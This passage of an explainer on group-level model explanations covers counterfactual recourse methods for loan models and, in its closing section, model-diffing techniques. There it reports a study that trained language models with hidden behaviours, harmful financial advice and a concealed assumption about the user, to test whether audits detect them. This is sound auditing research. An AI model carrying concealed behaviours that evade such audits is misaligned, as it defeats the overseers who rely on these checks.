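A decision tree that describes the outputs for the five rejected types needs no branches, since "reject" is correct for all of them. A method that uses only real members of the group therefore has no difference in outputs to explain.

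Permutation importance, a common global method, does give an answer. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases, reruns the model and counts the outputs that change. One of the five rejected types has a steady income, so after income is shuffled, each type has a 1/5 chance of having one. Three of the five have no steady income but do have low debt or a long history, so the model approves 3/5 × 1/5 = 12% of the shuffled cases. Shuffling either debt or history instead changes 8% of the outputs.

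But everyone the model approves after the shuffle is outside the group, such as an applicant with steady income and low debt. The method found a difference only by creating these outsiders, so it makes more sense to choose them deliberately. The table shows how many of the five rejections change, on average, when one feature takes values from different comparison groups.

| Source of the new values | Income | Debt | History |
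|---|---|---|---|
| The five rejected types | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| All eight types | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| The three approved types | 60% | 13% | 13% |

Income ranks first in every row, but its lead over the other features depends heavily on the comparison group. An auditor who asks why these people didn't get loans probably means the comparison in the last row. So a group explanation needs a comparison group, much as an attribution for one applicant needs a baseline.

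Some groups contain members with different outputs, which can be compared with each other. For example, the model approves one of the four types with a short history, so an auditor can explain the difference between that type and the other three without looking at anyone outside the group.

Differences between explanations can also come from the choice of comparison group rather than from the model. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains the same person's output several times, using integrated gradients with a different baseline for each protected group, such as men and women. It treats a large variation in the shares as a sign that the model reasons differently depending on the group. But the shares can vary even if the model applies one formula to everyone, because the groups' average inputs differ. Suppose a score is income minus debt, and an applicant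 earns $50,000 and owes $20,000. If the comparison group averages $40,000 of income and $20,000 of debt, income accounts for the whole difference in score. If the group averages $50,000 of income and $10,000 of debt, debt accounts for all of it.

### Reasons that cover several people

No single sufficient reason covers all five rejections. "No steady income" covers four, and "high debt and short history" covers two. To cover all five, the auditor has to join these reasons with "or", which gives the model's complete rule for rejecting people. A full explanation of this group is therefore a global explanation of rejection. Explaining a group as a unit saves the most effort when its members share a reason, as the four types without a steady income do.

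A reason for one person's output already implies a group, namely everyone else to whom that reason applies. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this into a test. If a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to other photographs with zebras, even if it explains some of those labels by pointing to a baobab tree. They define two scores for the explanation of a case:

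- Consistency is the fraction of cases *given* the same explanation that get the same output.
- Sufficiency is the fraction of cases the explanation *applies to* that get the same output, whatever explanation they were given.

Suppose a lender explains our applicant's rejection by her short history and every other rejection by a lack of steady income. Both explanations are perfectly consistent, because the lender gives them only to people it rejected. But "short history" also applies to her approved neighbour, who has steady income and low debt, so its sufficiency is 3/4. By comparison, "high debt and short history" has a sufficiency of 1.

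For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. An auditor can estimate it for any explanation with a clear scope, using only a file of cases, outputs and explanations. The file has to include approved applicants as well as rejected ones. If it contains only rejections, even "steady income" gets a perfect score as a reason for rejection, because everyone in the file with a steady income was rejected. The score falls to 1/4 when all applicants are included.

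SHAP has perfect consistency by construction, since the shares and the baseline add up to the output. This is of limited use because two people rarely have exactly the same shares. On income data, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated a consistency of 0.02 for exact SHAP values and 0.95 after coarse rounding. Their estimate gives no credit to an explanation that occurs only once, because the data contain nothing to check it against, so the low figure doesn't mean that SHAP was wrong. They prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one that scores 0.5.

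Both scores, like an anchor's precision, depend on who is in the population. When the researchers split the income data into two populations with different proportions of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP had the highest in the other. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reason that held for last year's applicants will hold for this year's.

### Changes that would help several people

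An auditor can also look for one change that would reverse many rejections. In the table below, a shared change gives everyone the listed values, and anyone who already has a listed value doesn't need to change it.

| Shared change | Rejections reversed | Features changed per person helped |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Steady income | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Steady income and low debt | 5 of 5 | 1.4 |
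| A choice between the last two | 5 of 5 | 1.2 |

A steady income is easy to describe and requires little change, but it leaves two people without a loan. Adding low debt helps everyone, but it requires an unnecessary change from the applicant with high debt and a long history, who needed only a steady income. Offering both options lowers the average to 1.2, the lowest possible, but makes the explanation longer. Researchers who look for shared changes constantly have to balance how many people an explanation covers, how much those people must change, and how simple the explanation is.

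A shared change may not explain each member's output well. A steady income and low debt would get our applicant a loan, but her rejection didn't depend on her income.

*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best shared change may not be the best change for anyone in the group. Suppose a model would approve Ana if twice her increase in income plus her reduction in debt came to at least $12,000, and would approve Ben if his increase in income plus twice his reduction in debt came to at least $12,000. The smallest change for Ana, in total dollars, is to earn $6,000 more, and the smallest for Ben is to owe $6,000 less. Neither change works for the other person. The smallest change that works for both is to earn $4,000 more and owe $4,000 less. An auditor who collected each person's best counterfactual and chose the most common one would not find this shared change.

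The auditor doesn't need to reverse every rejection if her question is about a rate. *DISCOVER* (2026) is a solver for distributional counterfactuals, which shift a group's inputs until its outputs reach a target. For example, the approval rate for people with a short history would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 if those with low debt also had a steady income.

### Four ways to search

The loan model has so few features that we can try every change. For larger models, *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, a method that produces two-level rules. The outer level describes a subgroup, and the inner level specifies what its members should change, as in "For people with steady income, if debt is high, lower it." The software builds candidate rules from combinations of feature values that are common in the data. It then searches for a set that covers many people, reverses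 their outputs and requires small, easy changes, within limits on the number and length of the rules. On three datasets, accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules.

The software needs to know which changes are easy. Experts find it hard to put a number on this, so Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking them to compare two features at a time. If *p* is the fraction who consider feature *i* harder to change than feature *j*, the costs β satisfy

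p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If three quarters of the experts think income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's cost is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The costs are still the same for everyone, whatever their circumstances. The researchers generated the comparisons in their experiments at random, so the reported costs don't reflect anyone's real effort.

GLOBE-CE, from Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, keeps only the direction of the change the same for everyone and lets its size vary:

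x′ = x + kδ

Here δ is the shared direction and *k* is the smallest multiple that reverses this person's output. Suppose one applicant must cut her debt by $2,000 and another by $9,000. A fixed change either helps only the first or requires both to cut $9,000. With a shared direction, each cuts only as much as they need to, for an average of $5,500. On German credit data, one direction reversed 81.2% of rejections by changing only people's account status. Extending it to the telephone and employment features raised this to 93.9%, while the average cost rose only from 1.00 to 1.12.

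Kavouras and colleagues object that if everyone needs a different amount, the explanation can contain as many separate changes as there are people. This objection seems a little too strong, since "pay off some debt, usually between $2,000 and $9,000" is still easy to understand, but it's fair if the lender wants to offer everyone the same terms.

Their own method, GLANCE, has a version that works as follows:

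1. Sort the rejected people into many small clusters by their features.
2. Find several different changes that would reverse the output for the average member of each cluster.
3. Merge clusters whose members are similar or need similar changes, until only the desired number remain.
4. For each remaining cluster, keep the change that works for the most members.

People with very different finances can be grouped together if the same change would help them. The method produces a set of changes, and each person takes the easiest one that works. A second version builds a decision tree and assigns one change to each subgroup, which suits an auditor who wants to compare subgroups or a lender who needs a clear policy.

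The newest of these methods, SOGAR, also assigns one change to each branch of a small tree. Earlier methods return one compromise between cost and coverage. Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, compute every tree of a given depth for which no other tree is better on one of the two and at least as good on the other. The user can then decide how many failures to accept. These are their results for a tree-based model of German credit data, including CET, an older tree method:

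| Method | Cost | People still rejected | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.41 | 13% | 2,363 |
| CET | 0.12 | 25% | 151 |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.92 | 25% | 6 |
| GLANCE | 0.50 | under 1% | 8 |
| SOGAR | 0.09 | 2% | 26 |

A person's cost is the largest shift needed in any one feature, measured as a fraction of the population. Moving from the median income to the 90th percentile has a cost of 0.4. SOGAR minimises this exact measure and GLOBE-CE doesn't, which explains some of the gap. SOGAR's figures also come from whichever of its trees had the lowest sum of cost and failures.

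Each team tends to report that its own method does best. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), who developed none of these methods, compared several of them on the same models and data. AReS was only moderately successful at reversing outputs, while GLOBE-CE and GLANCE almost always succeeded. Methods that assign changes to subgroups succeeded somewhat less often but made smaller changes.

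A change that reverses the output for a group must also produce applicants who could exist. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) measured how plausible the changed cases were, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a logistic regression model of home-equity credit. AReS scored 0.07, GLOBE-CE 0.13 and GLANCE 0.00, against 0.46 for the paper's own method. A change chosen to suit hundreds of people may well give some of them an impossible combination of features.

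### What people learn from shared changes

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS with a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as other people. Of the participants who saw AReS's rules, 90% noticed a bias and 70% described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averages of individual explanations, two noticed a bias and none described it correctly.

This test favored AReS because the researchers built the biased model out of two-level rules, the form AReS produces. They ran further tests with 36 other people. For a neural network, 88.9% of those given AReS rules noticed the bias, compared with 44.4% of those given averages. For logistic regression, both groups reached 88.9%. The rules seem to help most when the model is complicated, although the studies were small.

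Rules can also mislead people by leaving out how many applicants each one covers. Ley and colleagues built a model in which most rejected women needed an easy change and most rejected men needed a harder one. Seven of the eight people who saw AReS's rules thought there was a bias in the changes required, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which showed how many people each change would help, described it correctly. With a second model, four of eight did so with GLOBE-CE and again nobody did with AReS. The researchers recruited 24 people but excluded eight from the analysis, partly because some failed a comprehension question.

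Both studies tested whether people could spot a bias, while a larger experiment tested whether shared changes help people predict a model's outputs. The idea of using shared changes came from dairy farmers who used a model to predict which cows would fall ill. If five cows have similar blood-cell counts, a farmer may learn more from one healthy target value for all of them than from five different ones.

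*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for explaining a group of similar cases together. The method finds individual counterfactuals for five similar cases and identifies the features that these counterfactuals change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases with the other output, and keeps the values that change the output for the most members of the group.

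In one study, 207 people learned to predict whether a model would classify someone as earning over $50,000. Some saw a separate counterfactual for each case, such as working 45 hours a week for one person and 62 for another. Others saw the same counterfactual for all five similar cases, such as working 50 hours, and some of them also got a hint that the person belonged to a group of similar people.

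| Explanations during practice | Correct predictions afterwards |
|---|---|
| Separate counterfactuals | 81.6% |
| Shared counterfactuals | 83.9% |
| Shared counterfactuals with a hint | 83.2% |

The three groups did not differ significantly, but Warren and colleagues found a significant upward trend across them and describe the improvement as "modest but definite". "Definite" seems too strong, since people with the hint did slightly worse on average than those without it. Everyone was already right about 80% of the time during practice, which left little room to improve, so a harder task might show a clearer benefit.

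### Where the groups come from

An auditor often knows in advance which groups she wants to compare, because the law or her client names them. AReS lets her restrict the outer rules to features such as sex or race, and GLANCE's tree version lets her choose the features it splits on. She can then see whether one group would need harder changes than another.

Chatzis and colleagues did this with an income-prediction model that gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR produced 4,142 trees, and in 96.4% of them the sum of cost and failures was higher for women who got that prediction than for men who did. A method that returned only one tree might have returned one with the smallest gap.

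Some of this gap may come from the summary rather than the model. The search minimises the total over everyone, and 56% of the people with unfavourable predictions were men, so the changes it found may suit men better. Different changes might have been as easy for women as these were for men. Ley and colleagues point out that a comparison between groups is reliable only if it uses the lowest cost for each group. Searching separately for women and men would show how much of the gap remains.

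If the auditor doesn't know which groups matter, she can look for cases that the model treats alike. Regional effect methods draw a curve for each case showing how its output changes as one feature varies, then split the data into regions where the curves are similar. Among the methods Meng and colleagues describe, VINE clusters the curves, REPID splits the data with a tree, and GADGET extends the approach to more features at once.

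In the loan model, debt affects the output only for people with steady income and a short credit history, but averaging the effect over everyone hides this. Splitting by income separates out people without steady income, for whom debt never matters. The effect still varies among people with steady income, so the method splits them by credit history. This gives three regions: no steady income, steady income with a long history, and steady income with a short history. Within each region, debt has the same effect on everyone.

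These regions show where a feature matters, unlike groups that share a reason for rejection, which show why people got that output. Our applicant and her approved neighbour are in the same region because debt decides the outcome for both. The regions also depend on which feature the auditor asks about, and they may cut across the groups that a discrimination law protects.

Groups found by a search need checking on new cases, because a search that tries enough splits will find some striking pattern by chance. SOGAR's results held up well on cases the search hadn't used, where 95.9% of its trees were still worse for women.

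### Comparing two sets of texts

Suppose the lender uses a language model to write a letter to each applicant, then replaces the model with a newer version. An auditor wants to know how the letters have changed, but letters have no fixed columns to shuffle or split on. "Model diffing" methods compare two sets of outputs and describe the differences in words.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both give two models the same 1,000 prompts. One method uses another language model to list the differences between each pair of responses, then clusters similar differences and summarises each cluster as a statement such as "Model A uses more tables". The other runs all the responses through a separate model that has a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into more recognisable features. The method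 then picks out the features that are active much more often for one model's responses than for the other's and turns them into statements.

To check the statements, the researchers used 500 new prompts and a language model as a judge. A statement's frequency is how often the judge sees the described behaviour differ between the two responses, and its accuracy is how often such a difference points to the right model. These measures resemble the coverage and precision of an anchor, and an auditor needs both. One statement was that a model the researchers had trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This difference matters far more than many common ones, and the statement was 100% accurate, but its frequency was only 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs).

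The two methods were about equally accurate. They also found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. The researchers confirmed by counting that the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%. The language-model method described the change as presenting organised information in tables, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that draw the tables.

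Both methods failed to find a hidden assumption. The researchers used a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, but its responses to these prompts never stated the assumption. The methods instead picked up a real side effect of the training, which was that responses were shorter and less detailed. An auditor who compared ordinary letters could miss a bias in the same way if few applications led the model to show it.

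A list of differences also doesn't explain them. If letters to women are more discouraging than letters to men, the reason could be the applicants' sex or their finances. The auditor could make two copies of each application that differ only in the applicant's sex, run the lender's model on both and compare the two sets of letters. A consistent difference would show that sex affected what the model wrote, even if no single letter looked suspicious.
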